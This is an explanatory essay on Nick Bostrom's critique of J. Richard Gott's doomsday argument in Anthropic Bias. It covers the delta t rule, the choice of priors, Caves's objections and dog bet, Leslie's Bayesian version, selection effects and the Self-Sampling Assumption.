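# Nick Bostrom on J. Richard Gott's Doomsday Argument in Anthropic Bias

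## Gott's argument and how Bostrom restates it

The doomsday argument holds that our place in the sequence of all human births makes early human extinction more probable than we thought. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published one version in *Nature* in 1993, in a paper titled *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The philosopher John Leslie had published another in 1989, after hearing rumours that the physicist Brandon Carter had thought of the argument but not published it. Gott developed his version independently.

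Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, examined both in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book about observation selection effects, the biases that arise because every observation needs an observer in a position to make it. One of its opening examples is a fishing net with a wide mesh. If the net lets smaller fish through, we can learn nothing about them from a catch of a hundred fish all longer than six inches. Similarly, we can learn little about how easily intelligent life arises on Earth-like planets from the fact that it arose here, because anyone who asks must come from a planet where it did.

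In Chapter 6 of the book, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom discusses Gott's version of the argument and then Leslie's. He calls Gott's incorrect and Leslie's "a great improvement", though one with gaps. He fills some of the gaps to give the argument its best chance, but tells the reader in advance that he thinks it fails. He worries that people will dismiss it for the wrong reasons. Several years earlier, in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), he had noted that most people who meet the argument think it obviously false but disagree about what is wrong with it.

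A prior probability is how strongly someone believes a hypothesis before taking some evidence into account, and a posterior probability is how strongly they believe it afterwards. Under Bayes' theorem, the posteriors are found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Bostrom's "empirical prior" is the probability of a hypothesis given ordinary evidence, such as the known risks of war or asteroid impact, before considering birth rank or elapsed time. A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births, about 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century.

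Bostrom introduced the term Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) for the principle that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. Philosophers dispute which observers belong in that class. If it is the human species and N humans will ever live, each birth rank from 1 to N has the same probability, 1/N.

### The delta t rule

Gott bases his version on a general method he calls the delta t argument, which predicts how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. The method relies on the Copernican principle, the assumption that one's location is unlikely to be special. Gott extends this principle from places to moments in time.

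Suppose that something begins at one time and ends at another, and that somebody looks at it in between. Let r be the fraction of its whole duration that has gone by at the moment of looking. If nothing is special about that moment, Gott reasons, r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The past makes up r of the whole and the future makes up 1 − r, so the future is (1 − r)/r times as long as the past. That ratio exceeds a number Y exactly when r is smaller than 1/(1 + Y). Since r is uniform, the chance of its being that small is 1/(1 + Y) as well:

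P(future > Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

With Y = 1 the formula gives 1/2, so an estimate that something will last about as long again as it already has will be too high half the time and too low half the time. With Y = 1/3 the formula gives 3/4, and with Y = 3 it gives 1/4. The difference is a 50% chance that the future will last between one third and three times as long as the past. The 95% interval is calculated the same way. The chance that the future exceeds 1/39 of the past is 39/40, and the chance that it exceeds 39 times the past is 1/40, so the chance that it falls between the two is 38/40, or 95%.

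The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the rule, gives its general form in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). For any confidence level f, the limits on future duration are (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the past duration. The interval widens as the confidence level rises. At 50% the upper limit is nine times the lower one, and at 95% it is 1,521 times the lower one.

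Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which he visited in the summer of 1969, after graduating from Harvard, when it was eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, an article for *New Scientist*, Gott (1997) says that he knew nothing special about East–West relations and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down. He therefore assumed a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle two quarters of its lifetime. He told a friend that, with 50% likelihood, the Wall would last at least another two years and eight months (a third of its age) but less than another 24 years (three times its age). It came down in November 1989, twenty years later. The 95% limits would have been about two and a half months and 312 years.

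Gott first saw Stonehenge that same year, when it was, by his figure, 3,868 years old. The rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting between roughly 1,290 and 11,600 more years, and a 95% chance of lasting between 99 and about 151,000 more. Bostrom retells both cases and remarks that we may have to wait a while for the Stonehenge result.

One correct prediction at even odds is very weak evidence. Gott's test on New York theatre, which Bostrom's chapter omits, is better because the publication date of the *Nature* paper determined which shows he tested. On that day he noted the age of all 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway. Gott reports that 36 had closed by the time of the *New Scientist* article, all within the 95% limits. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* came fairly close to the upper limit. It had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, about 32 times as long.

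### The wedding and the universe

Gott allows exceptions to his rule. A wedding guest cannot use it to forecast how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. No one can use it on the universe as a whole either, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and so witness only part of its history.

Gott's rule fails in the wedding case because of the guest's reason for being there, not because the case involves a marriage. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott says that the rule does work for couples who were already married on some unrelated date, and he uses the publication day of the *Nature* paper as an example. Prince Charles and Princess Diana had then been married for 11.8 years, and they divorced 3.26 years later, which is within the rule's 95% limits but slightly outside its 50% limits.

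Bostrom complains that Gott says no more about the "all-important question" of when the rule applies in practice, although Gott's examples make it clear that he means it for a very broad range of real situations. Caves, working from Gott's scientific papers and a magazine profile, goes further and writes that Gott places no restrictions on the rule at all. This goes too far, because Gott makes exceptions for the wedding and the universe. Bostrom's complaint is fairer, since Gott gives a sensible reason for each exception but no general test. Someone with a new case has to guess whether it is more like the Wall or the wedding.

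### Counting births instead of years

To apply the rule to the human species, Bostrom replaces the calendar with a "population clock", which advances one unit with each human birth. He does this because the population has grown, and under SSA a person reasons as if randomly drawn from all people, so they are more likely to find themselves in a crowded period. Some six billion people were alive when *Anthropic Bias* came out, a tenth of the 60 billion born up to then. Yet a lifetime of 80 years is only one part in 2,500 of the 200,000 years for which, on Gott's figure, our species has existed. If we measure history in births, a person is equally likely to be at any position on the scale, as the delta t rule requires.

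Dividing 60 billion by 39 gives 1.54 billion, and multiplying 60 billion by 39 gives 2.34 trillion. Bostrom rounds these to a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births.

Turning that into a date requires an assumption about future population. Bostrom supposes that the world levels out at 12 billion people who live about 80 years each, which means 150 million births a year. The formula gives a 1/4 chance that future births will exceed three times past births, and so a 75% chance that they will not. Three times the 60 billion past births is 180 billion, which would take 1,200 years at 150 million a year. Bostrom therefore says that, on these assumptions, there is a 75% probability that disaster will end the species within 1,200 years. The probability reaches 50% after 60 billion more births, or 400 years.

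The rule limits the number of people still to be born, so the date by which they will all have been born depends on the birth rate. A larger population would use up the births faster. Bostrom points out that the rule is compatible with survival for millions of years if the population becomes much smaller or people live far longer. For example, 2.34 trillion births spread over a million years come to 2.34 million a year, enough to sustain about 187 million people with 80-year lives.

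The figures also depend on the estimated number of past births. An article in Scientific American applies the same reasoning to 117 billion births. Using that number in Bostrom's scenario would move the 75% point from 1,200 years to 2,340.

Gott's argument counts most heavily against space colonisation. If humans settled the galaxy, we would expect at least a billion times as many people in the future as there have been so far. Putting Y = 1,000,000,000 into the formula gives a probability of about one in a billion, the figure Bostrom reports as Gott's. Gott reaches it slightly differently in the *New Scientist* article, where colonising the galaxy multiplies the current population by a billion, which would put anyone alive today in the first billionth of all humans. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because a galactic population a billion times the six billion of 2002 would need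 only about ten lifetimes to produce a billion times 60 billion births.

### Gott's figures beside Bostrom's

In his best-known forecast for the species, Gott takes *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, divides and multiplies that age by 39, and gets a 95% interval of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. The total lifespan would then be between 205,000 and 8 million years. Gott finds it sobering that other species fall in the same range: 1.6 million years for *Homo erectus*, 300,000 for the Neanderthals and an average of 2 million for mammals. The *Nature* paper also applies the rule to human spaceflight, then 32 years old, and gives it between ten months and 1,248 more years. Gott concludes that because spaceflight may well end long before the species does, people should plant a colony on Mars while they still can.

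Gott also reasoned by counting people. By his later account, the 1993 paper already argued that you were probably born in a country with a larger population than the median country, which is reasoning about a random person. According to *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), Gott set out a variant in 1994 that starts from one's birth rank and gives each rank the probability 1/N. The *New Scientist* article also says that you are likely to live in a century of high population, because most people are born then, though it gives the forecast in years.

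The calendar and the population clock give very different results. On the calendar, the rule gives humanity a 97.5% chance of lasting more than 5,100 years. On the population clock, with Bostrom's 150 million births a year, lasting that long would take 765 billion births, or 12.75 times the number so far, and the chance of that is 1/13.75, about 7%. For the two clocks to agree, births would have to continue at their past average rate. Sixty billion births over 200,000 years is 300,000 a year, 1/500 of the rate in Bostrom's scenario. Anyone who accepts that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen people must either give up the figures in years or expect the population to collapse and stay low.

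So Bostrom's switch to births is a correction, and Gott's own remarks about crowded centuries support it. It also makes the argument gloomier than the one most readers of Gott will remember. Bostrom's chapter omits Gott's interval of 5,100 years to 7.8 million years and his comparison with other mammals, and it mentions the implications for space travel only in a footnote and in the figure for the galaxy. Someone who knew Gott only through Bostrom could easily take 1,200 years to be Gott's forecast, but it comes from putting Bostrom's population figures into Gott's formula.

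Bostrom restates Gott's formula, intervals and exceptions without change, but he replaces the principle behind them, which he calls the Copernican anthropic principle, with SSA. His main objection is that the rule uses only a thing's age and so ignores the empirical prior. This objection would hold however Gott measured age.

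## Prior probabilities: what Gott leaves out and Leslie puts in

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom calls Gott's neglect of the empirical prior a "crucial flaw" and gives an example. Suppose you belong to a terrorist group that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The explosives and detonators are ready, and your confederates will collect you at eleven. You know how old Stonehenge is, as Gott did in 1969, but you also know that it will probably be gone by morning.

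Gott's formula does not use that second piece of knowledge. One year is 1/3,868 of the monument's age, so the formula gives a probability of 3,868/3,869, or about 99.97%, that Stonehenge will stand for at least another year. The plotter would be foolish to believe this. Gott could reply that the plotter, like the wedding guest, is not there at a random moment. But the plotter knows that only from evidence about how long Stonehenge will last, so Gott would be conceding that such evidence is relevant.

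Bostrom uses the example to pose a dilemma. If Gott applies the rule to everything, he ignores relevant evidence. If he limits it to cases where we have no other relevant evidence, he cannot apply it to the human species, because we know a good deal that bears on our survival. Bostrom concludes that Gott's version of the doomsday argument fails either way. He first published the objection in 1997 and credits Caves with finding it independently, along with a second objection about selection effects.

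### The prior inside Gott's rule

Gott does not mention a prior in his 1993 derivation, but anyone who accepts his formula and also reasons by Bayes' theorem must hold a prior that leads to it. That prior is the Jeffreys prior, which Harold Jeffreys recommended for a positive quantity of unknown size. It makes the probability of a total duration T proportional to 1/T. Every doubling then has the same probability, so a total between 10 and 20 years is as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000.

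Now suppose that the thing turns out to have age t. If its total duration is T, and the moment of looking is equally likely to fall anywhere within it, the likelihood of finding that age is 1/T for any T of at least t. For a shorter T it is zero. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 1/T². The integral of 1/T² from t upwards is 1/t, so we multiply by t to make the probabilities add up to one:

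p(T, given age t) = t/T², for T ≥ t

The future exceeds Y times the past exactly when T exceeds (1 + Y)t. Integrating t/T² from that point upwards gives t/((1 + Y)t), and therefore

P(future > Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

This is Gott's formula. Caves accepts the algebra but argues that the selection effect changes the prior the rule needs from 1/T to 1/T².

Gott explains the prior with a puzzle from Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards the first tram he sees, which is number 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have? The Jeffreys prior gives a 50% chance that there are 200 or more and a 10% chance that there are 1,000 or more, the same answers as Gott's rule.

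A different prior would give different answers. If every duration up to a hundred times the present age is equally likely beforehand, and nothing longer is possible, then the same likelihood gives about an 85% chance that the thing will last at least as long again, compared with 50% under Gott's rule.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that the Jeffreys prior is reasonable for people whose information would stay the same if they multiplied every duration by a constant. They have no idea whether the thing in question typically lasts minutes or centuries. Caves gives several examples of people who do know the timescale. In one, a captive wakes beside a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that 20 have passed. Gott's rule gives the captive a one-in-three chance of at least 40 more minutes, although the gas is certain to come in ten.

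His example of the journal *Nature* is less extreme. It was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting more than another 492 years. Caves points out that loyalty to an institution and its management change over a generation or a lifetime. If an established journal runs a constant risk of closing, with an average survival of 60 years, its chance of lasting another 492 years is less than 0.03%. He does not insist on this model, and he offers another in which the risk falls with age. The chance is then about 3%, still far below Gott's 20%.

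We also know some of the time scales that matter for human survival. Gott himself notes that mammal species last two million years on average. Treating humans as a random mammal species, he gets a 95% interval of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years. The upper limit is close to the one his own rule gives, but the lower limit is about ten times higher. On the mammal figures, the chance of extinction within 5,100 years is about 0.25%, a tenth of what his rule gives.

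Other evidence points the opposite way, since no other mammal has built nuclear weapons. Their invention should have changed anyone's estimate of the risk, but Gott's forecast in years would have been almost the same in 1950 as in 1940, because ten years hardly alter the age of a species that is 200,000 years old. In the next chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says that the prior can legitimately come only from an assessment of the actual threats. He mentions nuclear war, germ warfare, self-replicating nanomachines and meteor impacts, and adds that we must also allow for dangers nobody has yet imagined.

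### Gott's replies to his critics

The argument over priors began soon after Gott's paper appeared. The *Bibliography* on Bostrom's website lists letters by P. Buch, Steven Goodman and A. L. Mackay in the 10 March 1994 issue of *Nature*, with a reply by Gott. Caves regards Buch's letter as the only technical comment on the paper that *Nature* published.

Buch objected that the rule depends on a prior that cannot be normalised. The sum of 1/T over all possible durations is infinite, whereas probabilities should add up to one. Gott answered that the posterior can be normalised, and Caves thinks he was right about this.

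Buch also objected that Gott's rule fails for exponential decay when the decay rate is known. An excited atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has already lasted, so its age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Gott agreed, and said he meant the rule for cases where the rate is unknown.

By agreeing, Gott accepted that evidence about a thing's lifetime takes precedence over his rule. The remaining dispute is whether we have enough such evidence about the human species. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000), an essay for the *New York Times*, quotes Gott as saying that the formula may give the best available estimate where "prior information is weak", and that this is true of how long intelligent species last.

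Gott later compared his rule to a telescope that locates an X-ray source within a large box on the sky. A better telescope may narrow the box, but the first result was still correct. His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared. The rule gave Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days in office, with 95% confidence. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of re-election, death and removal narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott argues that nobody has comparable records for other intelligent species, so for humanity we must accept the wider range.

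The comparison works for Clinton because each new piece of evidence narrowed the forecast to an interval inside the previous one. The Stonehenge plotter's evidence instead puts nearly all the probability on the next few hours, outside Gott's 95% interval, which starts 99 years from now. Even without records for other intelligent species, we have some knowledge of how a species might end. Gott's narrowest forecast for Clinton relied partly on a constitutional rule, which is knowledge of how presidencies end, so by the same reasoning we should use our knowledge of how species might end too.

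Caves tried to settle the matter with a wager. In late 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department at the University of New Mexico and had the list notarised. Six of the dogs were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these six dogs, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. If Gott believed his rule, he should have expected to gain $3,000 from the six bets, with only a 7/64 chance of an overall loss.

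Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) reports that Gott declined the bet, saying "I don't do bets." He also objected that Caves had biased it by picking old dogs, and said the rule would work for a dog drawn at random from the list. In his 2007 paper, Gott reports that all 24 dogs were still alive in April 2000 and so had passed their lower 95% limits. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any prospect of exceeding their upper limits, so he expected the 95% rule to succeed for at least 22 of the 24. In 2008 Caves checked on the six old dogs and found that all had died before reaching twice their age at the time of the bet, so he would have won $6,000.

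Gott is right that a fair test of the rule's overall success rate needs a sample chosen without regard to age. But this does not help his forecast for the human species. Caves replies that Gott makes forecasts for individual things whose ages he knows, and then wants to be judged on a whole collection. We think a twelve-year-old dog is unlikely to reach 24 because we know how long dogs live. Bostrom criticizes the rule for leaving out this kind of evidence, and Caves had to use it to decide which dogs to bet on.

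### Monton and Kierland's defence

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend a more modest version of Gott's idea. They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about how long geysers spout. According to their signs, one geyser has been spouting for some minutes and another for years. The visitor would be surprised to see the second stop just then, but not the first. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on for longer, and the Jeffreys prior explains why.

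They also think that Caves misread Gott, who had said that evidence about longevity comes first, as in the case of decay. They admit that Gott does not always follow this rule. In a later book he invited readers to predict the length of their current relationships, although everyone knows something about how long relationships last.

They defend the rule partly by checking that it gives consistent results over time. Suppose the visitor applies it when a geyser has age t, which gives the density t/T², and then waits until it has age s. Ruling out every duration shorter than s and rescaling gives s/T², the same density the visitor would get by applying the rule afresh at age s. This consistency matters because Monton had earlier argued with Roush, in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), that certain versions of the argument are incompatible with Bayesian updating.

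Monton and Kierland find Gott's own justification for the Jeffreys prior circular. He argued that any intelligent observer could adopt it, and that its results would agree with the Copernican principle if we polled all observers. That will persuade only people who already accept the principle. Monton and Kierland prefer Jaynes's argument, but concede that its conditions seldom hold in practice. The Sun's finite lifetime, for example, arguably limits how long any process on Earth can last. For marriages, they keep the idea that an old one will probably outlast a new one but drop Gott's numbers. For people past infancy, even that idea fails, since the older someone is, the fewer remaining years they can expect.

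So they defend the claim that age is often evidence of future duration, which Bostrom's dilemma does not challenge. Their defense does suggest a way for Gott to escape the dilemma. Our evidence about a thing may be weak without being absent, and the right prior might then be close to 1/T and Gott's figures roughly correct. But someone would have to examine our evidence about human extinction to show that it is that weak, and Gott's rule was attractive because it needed only an age.

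### Leslie's calculation

Leslie starts from whatever empirical prior a person already has. *The Doomsday Argument* illustrates his method with two hypotheses, that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. For simplicity, Bostrom supposes these are the only possibilities. In the example, someone who has studied the risks but has not yet thought about birth rank gives the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%.

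The person then takes into account a birth rank of about 60 billion. Under SSA the probability of having that particular rank is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The first probability is a thousand times the second, so the calculation is

P(200 billion, given the rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50/50.95 ≈ 98%

A 5% risk of the smaller total has become near certainty. But the result depends on the prior. Someone who began with a probability of one in 10,000 would get

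(0.0001 × 1,000) / (0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.9999 × 1) = 0.1/1.0999 ≈ 9%

This person's estimate has risen about 900-fold, yet they can still be 91% confident of the larger total. With a prior of one in a million, the posterior is only about one in a thousand. Leslie's version therefore shifts probabilities but gives no fixed forecast. Bostrom reports that Leslie emphasises this himself and hopes the argument will make people work harder to reduce the risks. If they succeed, the prior changes, and so the posterior does too.

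The size of the shift also depends on which totals we compare. If the alternative to 200 billion were 400 billion, the likelihood ratio would be two instead of a thousand, and a prior of 5% would rise only to 9.5%.

The posterior can also depend on the shape of the prior. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives Bostrom's two totals equal prior probabilities, and the simple calculation then gives a posterior of 99.9% for the smaller one. The paper then treats the chance that a species like ours dies out at the smaller total as itself unknown, with an average of one half. If that chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the posterior is 86%. If values near one half are more likely, it can fall to 66%. All three calculations start with a 50% probability of early extinction, but they treat our uncertainty about it differently.

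Gott's rule, applied to population rather than time, is in effect Leslie's calculation with a fixed prior. If we give each possible total N a prior proportional to 1/N and multiply by the likelihood 1/N, we get Gott's formula again. Leslie instead lets people use their own priors. As a result, Monton and Kierland point out, Leslie's reasoning always makes early extinction more probable than before, but Gott's can make a pessimist more optimistic. Suppose someone gives our species a 1% chance of reaching a total age of one million years. It would have to survive another 800,000 years, four times its past, and Gott's formula gives that a probability of 20%.

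This is much of why Bostrom prefers Leslie. He also finds Leslie "much more explicit than Gott about the philosophical underpinnings", although Leslie writes more informally and argues largely by analogy. Criticism of the Jeffreys prior therefore does not undermine Leslie's version. In the *Preprint archive* on his website, Bostrom regrets that Caves appears unaware of it in his 2000 paper.

Ignoring the prior can mislead critics of the doomsday argument too. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver claimed that the argument would lead a reader to expect to die before finishing their article, if the reader counted the minutes since first learning that it could apply to a lifespan. Bostrom replies that the prior probability of dying in the next half-hour is extremely small for most people. If it is one in a million, even a thousandfold increase raises it to only about one in a thousand. He also denies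 that the argument applies to individual lifespans in this way.

Korb and Oliver also objected that a doomsayer could put off the end of the species simply by considering more hypotheses about very large populations and giving every hypothesis the same prior. Bostrom answers that anyone could have used this method to stop worrying during the Cuban missile crisis. People who accept the doomsday argument should start from the same prior as people who reject it.

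### Guessing that we are not in the first tenth

Bostrom gives Gott's reasoning some credit. A Cro-Magnon who used it would have badly underestimated how many people were still to come, which some people regard as a refutation. Bostrom replies that a method can mislead a few people and still work well for most. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans who will ever live, 90% of them will be right.

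If someone with a birth rank of 60 billion guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all people, they are guessing that fewer than 600 billion people will ever live. Gott's formula gives the same 1/10 probability that this guess is wrong and future births will exceed nine times past births. The success rate doesn't depend on a prior, because nine tenths of people come after the first tenth, however many people there are.

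Korb and Oliver had tried to show that such guesses are hardly better than tossing a coin. They imagined a population of 1,000 people, numbered 1 to 1,000, in which each person guesses that the total is at most twice their number. Then 501 people are right and 499 are wrong. Bostrom points out that they chose the boldest guess that a doomsayer would bet on at even odds. If each person guesses that the total is at most three times their number, 667 are right, and if they guess at most thirty times, 967 are right.

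These success rates are for everyone taken together, so a person who has other evidence need not be 90% confident. Similarly, half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that does not give a twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24. Bostrom adds that people can improve on the simple guess by using further empirical information, as Leslie's version allows. An astronomer who discovered a large asteroid on course for Earth would have good reason to expect far fewer future births than Gott's formula suggests, even though the astronomer's birth rank would not have changed.

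## Random sampling: when the present moment can be treated as a random one

Gott's rule also requires the moment of observation to be random. He justifies this with what he calls the Copernican anthropic principle, according to which your location among intelligent observers is "picked at random" from all of them, past, present and future, "any one of whom you could have been". In *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom compares several such principles and writes that Gott's "comes closer than any of the others we have examined" to the basic idea.

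Gott's principle improves on other anthropic principles because it includes randomness. Brandon Carter's original anthropic principle holds that we can observe only what is compatible with our existence as observers. In a very large universe, that excludes almost nothing. Black holes emit matter at random, and if there are enough of them, some will emit human brains with any given experience. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a rival theory puts it at 3.1. Both theories predict that somebody will have the experience of measuring 2.7, so the existence of such an observer doesn't favour either theory. But if you regard yourself as a random observer, your own reading of 2.7 strongly favours the first theory, because hardly anyone would get that reading if the second were true.

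Bostrom has two complaints about Gott's wording, which he calls minor. One is that it suggests we were picked by a random process, such as God throwing darts at a map of the universe and creating a person wherever a dart lands, when we have no evidence of any such process. The other is that Gott assumes you could have been somebody else, and it is unclear what that means. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) avoids both problems because it is only a rule for reasoning *as if* one were a random sample. As Bostrom explains later in the book, people who accept SSA need not believe that they could have been Leonardo da Vinci. They only have to assign a probability to having their own position, given each hypothesis about how many people there are.

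Bostrom notes in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* that Leslie never formulates such a principle. Leslie argues that, without evidence to the contrary, we should think of our position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". He might be among the first 0.00001% of humans ever to live if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, but he is quite ordinary if it dies out soon, since he estimates that up to 30% of all the people born so far are alive now. This conveys the idea, but Gott's principle is more precise because it gives the exact probability for each birth rank that Leslie's calculation requires.

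The philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that the present moment can be treated as a random one unless something actually picked it at random. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, he accepts comparisons with drawing balls from an urn only where there is a real chance process to model. He finds no process that assigns people at random to dates in human history.

In Bostrom's *Dungeon* thought experiment, a hundred prisoners occupy a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, and each prisoner has to guess the colour of their own cell. It seems right to be 90% confident of blue, and if everyone bets on blue, ninety of them win. This holds whether a lottery put the prisoners there or they have been there since the beginning of the universe, provided they know nothing that bears on the colour, so we can reason this way without a chance process. But the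 number of prisoners in *Dungeon* is fixed, whereas the doomsday argument compares hypotheses on which different numbers of people exist.

### Finding something in progress

A moment can be random within a thing's lifetime or within some longer period, and this affects what we can infer. Suppose you visit a city at a random moment in a thousand-year period during which a wall goes up and later comes down. You have a 2% chance of seeing the wall if it lasts 20 years and a 10% chance if it lasts 100 years. Seeing the wall is therefore evidence that it lasts a long time.

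In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom objects that Gott leaves out this selection effect. The physicist Ken Olum traces the objection to Buch's 1994 letter to *Nature*.

Bostrom concludes that Gott's rule is legitimate only if the period your observation could come from depends on how long the thing lasts. If the Berlin Wall was going to stand from 1961 to 1989, your visit had to fall between those years, and if it was going to stand until 2061, your visit had to fall between 1961 and 2061. A tourist has no reason to believe that the timing of a visit is tied to the Wall's lifespan in this way. Gott would presumably have graduated in 1969 and been free to travel even if the East Germans had already pulled the Wall down.

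An example with invented numbers shows how much the effect matters. Something is 10 years old, and before we learned its age, we thought every total duration up to 100 years was equally likely. What is the chance that it will end within the next 10 years?

- Gott's rule ignores the prior and gives 1 − 1/(1 + 1) = 50%.
- If we include the prior, we multiply it by the likelihood 1/T for each total duration T from 10 to 100 years. The chance that T is below 20 is then ln(20/10)/ln(100/10), or about 30%.
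- If we include the selection effect as well, the chance of finding the thing in progress is proportional to T, which cancels the 1/T. All totals from 10 to 100 years are equally likely again, and the chance is 10/90, or about 11%.

In the last calculation, the thing's age only rules out total lifespans of less than 10 years. Caves shows that this holds for any prior, if the thing was equally likely to begin at any time. As with the dogs, half of the things in progress at a random moment are in the first half of their lives, whatever the prior, but this no longer helps once we know a thing's age. Someone who walks into an hour-long lecture at a random moment has an even chance of arriving in the first half, but once they look at the clock, they know exactly how much is left.

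Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, tests the selection effect on radioactive decay, where physicists already know the answer. If a nucleus's age equals the average lifetime for its kind, its chance of lasting that long again is about 37%. Combining the correct prior with Gott's likelihood, without the selection effect, gives about 22%. Including the effect gives the correct 37%.

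Olum also explains why Gott predicted Broadway runs so well. He collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. They cluster around 50 to 100 days, and beyond that the probability of a total run T falls roughly as 1/T^1.7. Gott's prior gives long runs too much probability, but he also ignores that a show observed in progress is more likely to be one with a long run. These two errors largely cancel, which leaves his 1/T² close to the true curve. For a show past the cluster, Olum's curve gives about a 62% chance of running as long again, compared with Gott's 50%. Gott's rule is less accurate for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data the figure is 78%.

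Monton and Kierland reply that the prior might already describe things in progress, in which case applying the selection effect would count it twice. In the illustration above, 11% is correct if the uniform prior covers everything of that kind that ever begins, and 30% is correct if it covers only those now under way. Monton and Kierland also point out that Caves and Olum assume that things of that kind begin at random times. If we knew that all of them existed now, there would be no selection effect.

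Both replies are sound, but they make Gott's rule depend on what we know about the thing and how we came across it. Monton and Kierland illustrate the second point with geysers. Suppose all geysers spout either for an hour or for years, and a tour bus takes you to see one start. When you leave a few minutes later, you have learned nothing about which kind it is, because you would have seen those minutes either way. If the bus had instead happened to drive past a geyser that had been spouting for a few minutes, that would be evidence for the shorter time. If a guide takes you to see a geyser's single jet of purple water, you are there at a special moment, but Gott's rule could still apply if you have no idea whether the purple jet comes early or late. This goes some way towards the general test that Bostrom found missing from Gott's work.

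### Outsiders

If we consider only humans, Bostrom's condition seems to hold for the doomsday argument, because no human could have observed the human species before it began or after it ended. But other intelligent beings could exist at those times, and if they belong in the reference class, you cannot simply reason as if you were a random human. Bostrom's no-outsider requirement says that anyone applying SSA must include everyone who belongs in the reference class. Gott words his principle to cover all intelligent observers, and he leaves out non-humans only when he applies his rule to our species alone.

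To show what can go wrong, Bostrom supposes you know that there are a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people over its whole history, and a million large ones, each with 200 trillion. Humanity is one of these, but you don't know which kind. He doesn't specify a prior, so we will use the 5% probability of the smaller total from Leslie's calculation.

Being human is evidence that humanity is large. A large civilisation has a thousand times as many members as a small one, so a random person is a thousand times as likely to belong to it. This lowers the probability that humanity is small from 5% to about 0.005%. But you are also among the first 200 billion people of your species, as is everyone in a small civilisation but only one person in a thousand in a large one. This raises the odds that humanity is small a thousandfold, which returns the probability to exactly 5%. If you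 had left the aliens out, the probability would have risen from 5% to 98%.

The same reasoning explains why Bostrom refuses to apply the doomsday argument to individual lives. If you live to 90, this moment may be unusually early among all your moments, so the argument would shift probability towards an early death. But other people's moments are outsiders, and we know roughly how many people die young and how many die old. A random moment of human life is more likely to belong to a long life than to a short one, which cancels the shift.

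Leslie rejects the no-outsider requirement. Bostrom thinks this is a mistake and suspects it comes from Leslie's views on which beings belong in the reference class. So although Leslie handles priors better than Gott does, Leslie's version of the argument has no advantage on this point.

It is less clear that the requirement protects us from the doomsday argument. In an earlier paper, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Bostrom wrote that the argument works as intended only if there are no extraterrestrial civilisations. He makes a weaker claim in the book, that merely suspecting aliens exist does not undermine the argument as long as we have no information about what fraction of their civilisations are small.

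Suppose there are a million intelligent species, and each will have the same total number of members, either 200 billion or 200 trillion. You are equally likely to be human in both cases, so being human no longer favours the larger total. But you are a thousand times as likely to be among the first 200 billion members of your species if the total is 200 billion. A prior probability of 5% for the smaller total therefore rises to 98%, just as it did without the aliens. Your early position is now evidence about how large intelligent species get in general, and therefore about how large ours will get.

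We have no census of alien civilisations, so on Bostrom's own account the requirement does not yet block the doomsday argument.

### Observers who might have existed

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) would cancel the doomsday argument without any aliens. Under SIA, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, so you multiply each hypothesis's prior by its number of observers. In Leslie's calculation, this makes the odds on 200 trillion humans a thousand times higher. Your birth rank then makes them a thousand times lower, which returns the probability of the smaller total to 5%. The arithmetic is the same as for the two million civilisations, but here the additional observers exist only if the larger total is correct.

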